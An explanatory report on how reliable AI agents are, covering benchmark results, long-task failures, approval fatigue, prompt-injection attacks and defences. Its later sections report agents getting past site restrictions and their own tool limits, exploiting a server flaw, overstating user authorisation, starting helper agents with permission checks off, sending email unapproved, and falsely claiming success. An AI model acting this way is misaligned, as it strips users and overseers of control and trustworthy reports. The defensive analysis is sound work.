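The figures also show that tasks differ a great deal in how hard they are for the agent. If Astra had a 62.5% chance of success on every task, and each attempt were independent, the results would be:

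Pass@3 = 1 − (1 − 0.625)³ = 95%

Pass^3 = 0.625³ = 24%

Astra failed every attempt on many more tasks than this predicts, and passed every attempt on twice as many as predicted. In an average set of three attempts, it passed 48.8% of the tasks every time, failed 24.9% every time and had mixed results on the other 26.3%. On the tasks with mixed results, just over half of the attempts succeeded.

Three attempts per task are too few to show with certainty which tasks an agent completes reliably. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task passes three times in a row about half the time. If every unpredictable task were a coin toss, a quarter of them would give the same result three times by chance. The 26% of tasks with mixed results would then be three-quarters of the unpredictable ones, so about 35% of all tasks would be unpredictable, about 44% would always succeed and about 21% would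 always fail.

Dividing Pass^3 by Pass@1 gives the chance that, after one success, the next two attempts also succeed. This is 78% for Astra (48.8 / 62.5), 55% for Muse Wonder Full and 45% for GPT-6 Luna. If a weekly errand works the first time, that is good evidence that Astra can repeat it, but much weaker evidence that GPT-6 Luna can.

Unpredictable results don't seem to be limited to ShellBench. In *E-Bench* (2026), agents had to make exact changes in software products, with no credit for partial success. Kimi K3 completed 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts (Pass@3) but only 58.8% in all three (Pass^3). GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% and 57.6%. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports mixed results for 22.5% of the model-task pairs in Toolathlon, close to the share for Astra in ShellBench. The agreement is only approximate, because the models, tasks and number of attempts differ.

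### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model normally chooses among likely words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can diverge after a few steps. One might open the email from Marlowe Bistro and the other only the saved web page. But removing the deliberate randomness doesn't make an agent repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) set it to zero where the model allowed it and ran each task five times, and the results still varied. Small rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the server is, can change a word and then everything after it.

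Rabanser and colleagues scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five attempts, or fails on all five, scores 1, while one that succeeds on three of five scores 0.04. They tested 15 models, released over about two years, on customer service and general research tasks. The newer models completed more tasks, but consistency remained low and improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

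That last result seems to conflict with ShellBench, where the weaker models were much less likely to repeat a success. Part of the explanation is that Rabanser and colleagues' score counts an agent that always fails a task as perfectly consistent, while the chance of repeating a success excludes such tasks. The second measure is usually more relevant to users, because consistent failure doesn't help them.

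Reliability can also depend on how a user phrases a request. In the same study, models coped fairly well when a tool failed or returned data in a different format, but several did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. ShellBench repeats each request word for word, so a person who asks for a dinner spot in slightly different words each week may see more variation than its scores show.

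### What another attempt can fix

If Astra fails a task in ShellBench, there is a 34% chance that at least one of two further attempts will succeed. This is the 12.6-point gain from Pass@1 to Pass@3 divided by the 37.5% first-attempt failure rate. The same calculation gives 53% for Kimi K3 in *E-Bench*, where the average success rate was 73.8%. Retrying can therefore recover a useful share of failures, but about two-thirds of Astra's failures in ShellBench remain after two retries.

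Even this gain requires someone to recognise which attempt is right. A perfect check would raise the score to 75.1%, but picking one of the three results at random still gives 62.5%. Astra succeeded at least twice in about 63.6% of the sets of three, so a majority vote would add about one point and triple the cost, even if the software could always tell when two answers agreed.

In the dinner task, part of the rubric is easy to check. The agent could compare its note with the request and notice that the file names are missing. But confirming that Marlowe Bistro is closed means finding the email again, which takes almost as much work as the original task. If the agent missed that email three times, all three notes would match and be wrong.

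*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) shows that an agent's consistency is least useful as a sign of correctness on hard tasks, where users would most want one. Across 8,000 runs, agents that repeated the same steps were generally more likely to be right. This did not hold on hard questions, which the models answered correctly less than 40% of the time on average. In 61 cases, a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and in 52 of those its answers were wrong.

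Some errors recur because the agent misjudges what kind of situation it is in. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts its analytical tasks into three tiers by the decision they call for: "go", "divert" or "stop". In the "divert" tier, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. In the "stop" tier, GPT-6 Astra got each task right either in all three attempts or in none (its Pass^3 equalled its Pass@3), so retrying made no difference.

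Retrying also works better in a test than in real life. Each attempt in ShellBench starts with a fresh copy of the files, and most attempts end with a saved document that the user can ignore. A real agent may already have sent the invitation or paid the freight bill by the time someone notices the mistake, and the next attempt has to deal with the results.

### How far to trust the scores

The judge's mistakes matter more under all-or-nothing grading. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 89.9% of the 278 criteria that had a usable one. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so its errors leaned towards strictness. If that pattern holds more widely, some good attempts failed because of a single wrong verdict, and the true pass rates are somewhat higher.

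The evidence on safety is even weaker. People confirmed 81 of the 84 passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 fails. Seventeen fails are too few to calculate a corrected rate, but the result is a good reason to treat the 15.7% figure as approximate and probably too high.

The judge also grades inconsistently. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. It graded each attempt in the main experiment only once, so, as Koc acknowledges, some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge. Random grading errors can make steady successes and steady failures look like mixed results. Astra's Pass^3 of 48.8% may therefore understate its consistency, and its Pass@3 may overstate how much retrying helps.

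GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge, is also one of the models being ranked, and it comes from the same company as the model in first place. It may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. Comparing its verdicts on whole submissions with human verdicts, separately for each model, would show whether this happened. Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison for two models in ClawBench, but Koc and colleagues had people grade only individual criteria. Since only 1.1 points separate the top three models, even a slight bias could change their order. Bias is much less likely to explain the gap of about 40 points between Astra and GPT-6 Luna, which is also an OpenAI model.

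Koc is chief architect of the OpenClaw Foundation, and several of his co-authors help maintain OpenClaw. It ranked first among the harnesses, 0.01 percentage points ahead of Pi. After the rescoring without source and stale-information criteria, OpenClaw dropped to fourth and Codex rose from fourth to first, though all four leading harnesses were still within 1.5 points of each other. The data support the paper's claim that most harnesses perform about equally well on average, so OpenClaw's rank is not a good reason to choose it.

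Some of the tasks that no agent ever completes may themselves contain errors. An earlier review that Rabanser and colleagues cite found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. ShellBench had more human review than most benchmarks, which should reduce such errors. Outsiders can check only part of it, because Koc and colleagues plan to release only 20 of the 100 tasks and can't publish the original user requests for privacy reasons.

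The 62.5% score also depends on the choice of tasks. The scenarios come from common requests, but each task was reviewed for difficulty using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Most tasks contain a trap, such as an outdated record or two accounts with similar names, while many real requests don't. Astra would probably succeed more often if Zainab had only one restaurant in mind and it was open, but ShellBench can't show how much more often.

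## Errors, checks and recovery in long tasks

A typical ShellBench attempt lasts a few minutes and ends with a saved document. Claiming conference expenses or rearranging a family trip can take an agent hundreds of steps across several applications, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes a 50-step task 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Now suppose it also catches and repairs 80% of its errors. Only one step in 500 then leaves a lasting mistake, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time (0.998⁵⁰). In general,

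chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

Here e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, and n is the number of steps. In the table, e is 1%.

| Steps | No repair | 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 55% |

Errors in real tasks are correlated. How an agent reads a budget at the start may determine whether it gets all the later purchases right or wrong. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Opening the wrong menu takes an extra click to fix, but the user may never get back a payment to the wrong person.

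The number of steps alone is a poor guide to success. *WildClawBench* (2026) lists single runs in which Claude Opus 4.6, working in OpenClaw, scored 91% on a task about conference papers that took 56 tool calls, but only 5% on a task about a software project's contributors that took 19.

In the formula, repairing 80% of errors raises the success rate as much as making 80% fewer, and either improvement matters more as tasks get longer. Small gains in accuracy per step can also make progress on long tasks look sudden. If accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, success on a 10-step task goes from 90% to 99%, but success on a 300-step task goes from 5% to 74%.

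### Two tests of long tasks

By mid-2026 agents could do most of OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version. In June XLANG Lab released a successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent works on a simulated desktop with 31 imitation websites, including a mailbox, a bank and a team chat. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others it has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

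A program checks the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, sometimes with help from a judge model. The strict score counts only tasks that pass every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
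| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |

The top three models could send several actions at once, while the other two sent one at a time. Opus 4.8 fully completed a fifth of the tasks because its errors were concentrated in the others. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of meeting each checkpoint, it would almost never have met all 27.

Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But many short tasks were also hard. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44% had an average partial score below 30%. A person can easily close a moving pop-up or see that an edited picture looks wrong, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots often can't.

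*LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests work closer to a personal agent's, such as changing a flight or replying to an email. The benchmark began in April 2026 with about 30 cases and now has 134. Its 22 imitation services have working databases, so a cancelled order stays cancelled and can affect later steps. Each case has labels for what makes it difficult, such as involving several services, starting with corrupted data, leaving part of the user's goal unstated, or changing while the agent is working.

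Long and colleagues ran 17 models three times on each case. A pass required a score above 80 out of 100. Kimi-K2.7-Code had the highest average score, 76.0, and passed 51.5% of the cases in all three attempts. The four leading models averaged between 22 and 28 on the 19 hardest cases. The researchers had classed these cases as hard because DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on them. None of the four leading models comes from DeepSeek, so different companies' models seem to fail on the same cases.

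Among the strongest models, the sources of difficulty explained 18.6% of the variation in scores between cases, and the subject, such as email or shopping, explained 9.6%. Unstated goals caused one of the largest drops in score, but they changed the agents' visible behaviour less than other difficulties did because the agents carried out a plausible plan for the wrong goal.

Newer models do much better on long desktop tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November, reports that the model scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (87.2%), Gemini 4 Carbon (81.5%) and GPT-6 Astra (79.5%). These are partial scores on the tasks that run offline, so they can't be compared with the strict 20.6% from June. A model could get a partial score of 89% and still leave many tasks unfinished if it failed two or three of 27 checkpoints in most of them.

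### How a long errand goes wrong

XLANG Lab also published records of individual attempts. In one, the agent had to claim back a user's costs for attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. By step 9 the agent had read the employer's rules on account codes and attachments. It found the receipts in the mailbox, took the employee number from an old claim at step 139, and compared the receipts with the bank records at step 249. It started filling in the form around step 290 and submitted the claim at step 492. The claim scored 76% because the location for a daily allowance was wrong and some receipt images were missing. XLANG Lab found that agents often lose details like these from memory within a single task when they keep them only in their running reasoning, which the harness may shorten as the task goes on.

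A mistake near the start can also cause harm hundreds of steps later. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a programming project and upload it to the code-sharing site GitLab. At step 36, it saw a file of passwords and access keys and judged them irrelevant to the task. At step 56, it read a program that contained another secret key, a fake that researchers had planted, but used the program only to work out how the project ran. At step 391, it looked through the uploaded files, which included that program, and took them as proof that it had succeeded. It received full marks, but it had also uploaded the key.

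Information that is correct when the agent reads it can go out of date during the task. In one task, an accountant asked the agent to fill in purchase orders according to rules in a team chat. While the agent worked, new messages allowed an exception for one camera, raised the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changed the approved supplier. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form in order but missed a late approval for another purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

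Other agents stop before they have finished. MiniMax M3 had to collect a group of job applicants' CVs. It identified the applicants correctly but delivered only one of the expected files, missing those that had arrived by email or were behind links and passwords. Early stopping also accounted for many failures in MyPCBench, and Long and colleagues list it among the main obstacles in LiveClawBench.

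The user may not find out about any of this from the agent's last message. The model can write "Done" when the action never happened or happened with the wrong details. A check helps only if it covers the right detail. A user who was afraid of spiders asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a copy of a video-game recording with every spider blacked out. The model estimated the spiders' positions from a sample of frames and added 14 black boxes. It confirmed that the new video had the right length and number of frames, but about 8.5 seconds in, the box covered the right side of the picture while the spider was on the left.

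Agents spent little effort repairing mistakes. XLANG Lab classified what five models did during their attempts, and recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of that activity, even though the agents left most tasks unfinished.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gives some reason to doubt XLANG Lab's conclusion that basic skills such as clicking and coding are rarely the problem. This test divides over 300 shorter tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and grades each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, which grades only the end result. Common faults included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

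### Why long software tasks often succeed

By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This contrasts with OSWorld 2.0, partly because its main results come from older models. But XLANG Lab also found that task length explained less about success on its desktop tasks than in earlier research on software, where success depended mainly on how long a person would need.

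Errors are easier to avoid or repair in software than in errands, partly because a programming agent can run automatic tests after each change. A failed test often shows where the error is. In the formula above, tests raise r. An agent that books a dinner can check that the restaurant sent a confirmation, but it can't run a test to find out whether the friends will like the place.

Programmers also keep earlier versions of their files, so an agent can completely undo a bad change to code, but it can't completely undo sending six people an invitation with the wrong date. A programming task usually comes with a written description and existing code that shows how things should fit together, while the requirements for a dinner may be scattered across old messages or exist only in the user's head.

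Agents are also easier to train for software work than for personal errands. A great deal of code is available on the public internet, and automatic tests can grade millions of practice attempts. Private mailboxes are mostly unavailable for training, and only their owners can say whether an agent handled an errand well.

Finally, errands depend on other people. When an agent works on a copy of a software project, only the agent changes that copy. During an errand, a friend may reply late or drop out, or another customer may take the last table.

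These differences usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Programmers' everyday requests suggest that a task is not easy for agents just because it involves software. In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) turned real OpenClaw sessions into 281 tasks that a program could grade. The best of 14 models solved 65.8%, not far above the best ShellBench score, although the two tests differ in their tasks and grading. Many of the original requests relied on local files or left things unsaid, as errands do. A quarter of the 6,995 high-quality sessions did not yield a task with a workable automatic check. Published results on long software tasks tend to come from tasks that have such a check, which are also the ones where agents can best correct themselves.

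Agents can improve quickly at tasks where someone can judge the finished product. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, measures the share of projects in which an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and later 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which also had a stronger harness. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

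Many freelance projects have no automatic tests, so tests can't be the only reason agents have improved at long tasks. But a freelance project comes with a written brief, and the agent can revise its files repeatedly before the client sees them. It also doesn't have to coordinate with the client's friends or spend the client's money.

Skill at such projects doesn't translate directly into skill at everyday errands. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, half Fable 5.2's score, but the two models were less than a point apart on ShellBench.

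### Catching and repairing errors

The remedy that takes the least work is for the agent to check the final state before it reports success. It has to check the actual result, because its own summary will repeat any mistake it made. After booking a table, for example, it could reopen the reservation and compare the date, time and number of guests with the request.

Checking whether an action succeeded matters most when a page freezes just after the agent has pressed "confirm" on a booking. Before trying again, the agent should look for the reservation in the user's account or for a confirmation email. Some APIs prevent duplicate bookings by accepting a unique code with each request. If the same code arrives twice, the server returns the first result instead of booking again. A website that the agent operates by clicking may not have this protection.

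In one OSWorld 2.0 attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided submitting an incomplete visa application by checking the student's proof of funds. The application required proof of $18,000. After completing nine questionnaires, Claude noticed that the student's bank certificate showed only $12,000, so it stopped before the final signature and asked for another certificate. The new file had the same account number and dates as the old one and was in a hidden folder. Claude pointed this out and asked about it. In weaker attempts at this task, agents submitted the incomplete application.

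Long and colleagues found that models that checked their results more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.35), as did models that recovered well from errors (0.36). The link was stronger for models that repeated the same actions in a loop, which tended to score lower (−0.58). With only 17 models, a correlation of 0.35 could easily be due to chance, and stronger models may check more and succeed more without the checking causing the success. A direct test would run the same model with and without a required final check.

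Checkpoints limit how much work an error destroys. A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent can return to, such as a copy of a spreadsheet or a file listing the decisions made so far. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step attempts a 300-step task, discovers any error only at the end, and then starts again, it would need about 6,100 steps on average to finish a run without errors. If it could check its work perfectly every ten steps and return to the last good state, it would need about 330. Real checks miss errors and take steps of their own, so the actual reduction would be smaller. A written list of requirements could also have kept the allowance rules available until the agent filled in the expense claim.

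A second model can review the work before the agent acts on it. The reviewer needs access to the original messages and web pages, or it will repeat the first model's misreadings. It may also raise false objections. About one in five of the ShellBench fail verdicts that people checked were wrong, even though the judge had a rubric. A reviewer would have no rubric for an ordinary task such as booking dinner. If the reviewer is the same model as the agent, it may also accept the same wrong assumption.

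Giving an agent more steps doesn't seem to help it fix more of its errors. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Letting the agent send several actions at once helped a little, raising Opus 4.7 from 13.9% to 18.2% and Opus 4.8 from 18.5% to 20.6%. These gains are only two to five tasks out of 108, so some of the improvement may be luck.

Reversible actions make the remaining errors less serious. An agent can save an email as a draft, choose a booking with free cancellation, or move a file to the bin and leave it there. But it also has to keep whatever it would need to undo its work. While making a presentation, GPT-5.5 had trouble with the office program LibreOffice and force-closed the whole program five times, which could also have closed the user's other documents. When LibreOffice displayed an option to recover the lost work, the agent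 chose to discard the work and confirmed that choice.

A product can require the user's approval for steps that can't be undone, and the agent can leave those steps until last. In the dinner errand, the agent could book a table with free cancellation, reopen the reservation to check the date, and only then send the invitations.

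## Permissions, private data and malicious messages

Asking the user before an irreversible step prevents mistakes only if the user reads the request and the agent hasn't begun to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

On the dinner errand, an agent reads the group chat and calendar, opens restaurant websites and emails from people the user doesn't know, and sends invitations. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out can let an attacker steal the data. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but the agent could no longer do the whole errand. It would miss that Sam is vegetarian if it couldn't read the group chat, fail to find a table if it couldn't open websites, and leave the invitations to the user if it couldn't send messages. If the agent can also pay, an attacker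 could take money without seeing any private data.

### Ways of granting authority

Users can limit what an agent may do in several ways, and most products combine them.

| Form of authority | On the dinner errand | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account-wide access | The agent's browser is signed in to the user's mailbox | It can read, send or delete anything there |
| Limited scope | The agent can read the calendar but not change it | It can repeat what it reads to someone else |
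| Spending cap | The agent can pay up to £40 a month in deposits | It can spend the £40 at the wrong restaurant |
| Confirmation of each action | The user approves the booking and every invitation | The user may approve without reading |
| Standing approval | The agent can book any table with free cancellation | The rule may cover cases the user didn't foresee |

When a user connects a service through its API, the service gives the harness a token, a digital key that works only for certain kinds of request, known as its scope. A scope can allow more than its name suggests. For example, permission to read email often covers the whole mailbox, including login codes and password-reset links, so an agent that also has a browser could get into accounts the user never connected.

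A service can enforce limits on what an agent can access or do through its own servers, and a payment provider can enforce a spending cap, so the agent can't exceed either limit even if it makes a mistake. But an instruction such as "always ask before you send" works only if the model follows it.

Withdrawing an agent's permission doesn't necessarily delete the data it has already copied. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) cites reports that Instinct, an agent people can message through WhatsApp, keeps a user's stored emails after they disconnect their Gmail account, until they separately request deletion.

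### Approval fatigue

Asking users to confirm every action is less safe than it seems, because they get used to clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of permission prompts.

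That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless, and users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. But by June 2026, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for text commands to the computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a programming session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Showing fewer prompts would therefore help, but even testers who had seen only a few missed most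 of the dangerous commands.

An automatic check, the basis of Claude's Auto mode, blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%, and 110 commands would still have got through.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. A line of code is also harder to judge than "Pay £200 to this account", and people may read a payment request more carefully. The 89% also doesn't measure how often the check blocks something harmless. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure includes justified blocks.

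When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. Users therefore see prompts mainly when something unusual is happening, which should make the prompts easier to take seriously. A personal agent could similarly ask the user once, at the end of the dinner errand, to approve the restaurant, price and guest list, instead of asking about each click.

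### How prompt injection works

The user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as text in the same context window. Developers can label which is which, but the model can't reliably keep the email from influencing it the way the user's request does. If it treats an attacker's request as part of its task, it may forward a document or change a payment, using permissions the user granted for something else.

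AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gave researchers a standard way to test whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. An agent performs ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as banking, travel and Slack, and the benchmark records whether it completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. Both measures are necessary because an agent could resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

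Broad requests leave an agent more open to attack than precise ones, but they are also what makes a personal agent worth having. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, compared banking requests that left different amounts for the agent to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the choice of action open, 13.9% when it specified everything, and 23.2% for requests in between. A user who writes "deal with the letter from my landlord" gives the agent a reason to follow instructions in the letter, whereas "pay my landlord £800" leaves an attacker much less room.

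Memory can prolong an attack. One test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used hostile text containing an instruction to save a lasting rule, which could affect later tasks after the original message was gone. In their study of memory filters, Zhang and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded 3.1% of the time without memory and about 20% of the time after the user making them had planted innocent-looking notes. The attacker in that experiment was the user, but the result shows how readily a model treats its own notes as evidence of good intentions.

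### Attack rates in 2026

Older and cheaper models are still easy to attack. *INFUSE* (2026) used a judge model to score attacks and found that they succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across the models tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate of the models named in the paper's summary, at 41.9%. An attack can also disrupt the user's task even when the attacker gains nothing. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but the model completed 52.6% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% without one.

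The strongest models have improved quickly. In November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in programming environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some situations resisted attack much better than others. But a stranger can send a hundred emails almost for free, so the single-attempt rate understates the danger.

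By July 2026 the rates were far lower. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto mode. Without the automatic check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, its published safety assessment, also lists resistance to prompt injection as the area of agentic safety that improved most over Opus 4.8.

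No attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios, but that result is statistically consistent with a weakness in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them against the newer models might do better. The comparison with OpenAI applies only to that set-up, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI has since updated its review.

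### What the defences cost

Weaker models rely more on defences in the software around them, and those defences can stop them from finishing their work. *The Devil is in the Context* tested several defences on two older models. CaMeL has one model plan the steps from the user's request and keeps strangers' text from changing the plan. PromptArmor has a model look for hostile instructions and remove them before the agent reads the text. The table shows the results on the newly generated attacks.

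| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Llama | Tasks completed, Llama | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o mini | Tasks completed, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% | 5% | 32.5% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 35% | 12.5% | 75% |

CaMeL stopped the most attacks but cut GPT-4o mini's completed tasks by more than half. Many errands are hard to plan before reading the messages. For example, an agent can't decide how to answer Sam's email until it has read what Sam wants. PromptArmor let more attacks through than CaMeL but didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that each combination was tested on only about 40 cases, so small differences mean little.

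A filter can also do more harm than the attacks it prevents. In *AutoDojo*, standard attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time without a defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but when there was no attack, it lowered the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. *AutoDojo*'s own generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall.

Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much they cost. If hostile text appears in 1% of errands and the filter prevents a loss in 10% of those, then for every 1,000 errands it prevents one loss but leaves 351 errands undone. If a completed errand is worth £5 to the user, the average loss prevented must exceed £1,755 for the filter to be worthwhile. That might be the case for bank transfers, but it would not be for restaurant searches.

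Rules about particular actions interrupt the user less. *LivePI* (2026) added a two-layer defence to OpenClaw, including seven custom rules for risks such as cryptocurrency wallets, firewall controls and private email. No attack in its test succeeded against this defence. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence had a review rate of 0.89% and a block rate of 0.11%, so it would rarely interrupt the user. But the researchers wrote the rules for the environments they were going to test. Most users couldn't list their risks so precisely, and would have to rely on rules from the agent's maker.

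### Private information and its proper audience

An agent can send private information to the wrong person even when no one is attacking it. Suppose a colleague proposes a meeting on Thursday at 3:00, when the user has an appointment at a cancer clinic. The agent should use the appointment to rule out 3:00, but its reply should mention only that the user is free from 4:30. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this standard contextual integrity, meaning that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where it was shared. For example, patients expect a clinic to write to their family doctor but not to their employer.

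Ordinary permissions don't distinguish between using a fact and mentioning it, because the agent is allowed to read the calendar. Zhang and colleagues built a memory filter that greatly reduced leakage between unrelated parts of a user's life, but they define leakage as improper influence on the answer, which doesn't make this distinction either. A filter that kept the clinic appointment out of the context window would prevent the agent from disclosing it, but the agent might then accept the conflicting 3:00 meeting.

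A narrower tool would solve this case better. If the calendar returns only free and busy times when the agent writes to other people, the agent can avoid the clash without seeing the diagnosis, so it can't reveal it. The user might still want the agent to have full access for other tasks, such as finding the way to the clinic, so the harness would have to decide how much calendar detail to provide based on who will receive the result.

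An agent has good reason to disclose health information when it tells a restaurant that a guest has a nut allergy. Including the same information in a group invitation would be inappropriate if the guest had mentioned the allergy in confidence. Calendar settings can't distinguish between these cases, so a final check of outgoing messages would have to consider the recipient as well as the words.

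### Actions that users did not intend

During his month with Instinct, Bhatia saw a minor case of an agent exceeding its authority. He was using it to draft a reply to a company's public-relations representative, and it sent the email while he was still working on the wording. Nothing bad came of it, and Bhatia told the agent always to ask for permission in future. That instruction is a weaker safeguard than restricting the agent's permissions, because the agent could still send email and might forget or misread the rule. Instinct could not have made the mistake if it had been allowed to save drafts but not send them.

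An agent can also knowingly try to get around a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude reached data that a site had restricted to visitors with an access token or a paid account. It used link shorteners to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.

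These cases come from Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, so they don't show how often a customer's agent does the same. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that Anthropic also said its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, is not yet sufficient for searching and computer use.

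Persistence helps an agent finish ordinary errands, which may be why it is hard to stop agents from working around limits they should respect. If a booking page won't load, the user wants the agent to try the restaurant's other page. But the agent should stop if the page asks for payment or proof of identity, even though such a request also looks like an obstacle to finishing the task. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

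An agent that resists attackers better can still exceed its permissions. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those models, notes that they resist prompt injection better than before. But Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks, including by overstating what the user had authorised. In under 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with the permission checks switched off. Permission checks offer little protection if the agent can switch them off, so the harness or the outside service has to control them.

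### Trust or competence?

On one view, agents can already do much of what people need, but people hold back because they don't trust them. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that few people appreciate how much Willison's three-part risk limits what agents can be used for. A company or a careful user may have to deny an agent access to email or payments, however well it reasons.

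Many Claude Code users, by contrast, removed the permission prompts that were supposed to protect them, which suggests that inconvenience bothered them more than risk. But programmers can usually restore their files, and people may be more careful with their savings or medical records.

Test results suggest that competence also plays a large role. If every ShellBench attempt that failed only on safety had passed, the average pass rate would have risen from roughly 45% to 50%. Some of the safety failures were also errors of competence, such as paying the wrong freight bill, and a user who stops trusting an agent after such a payment is reacting to its mistakes.

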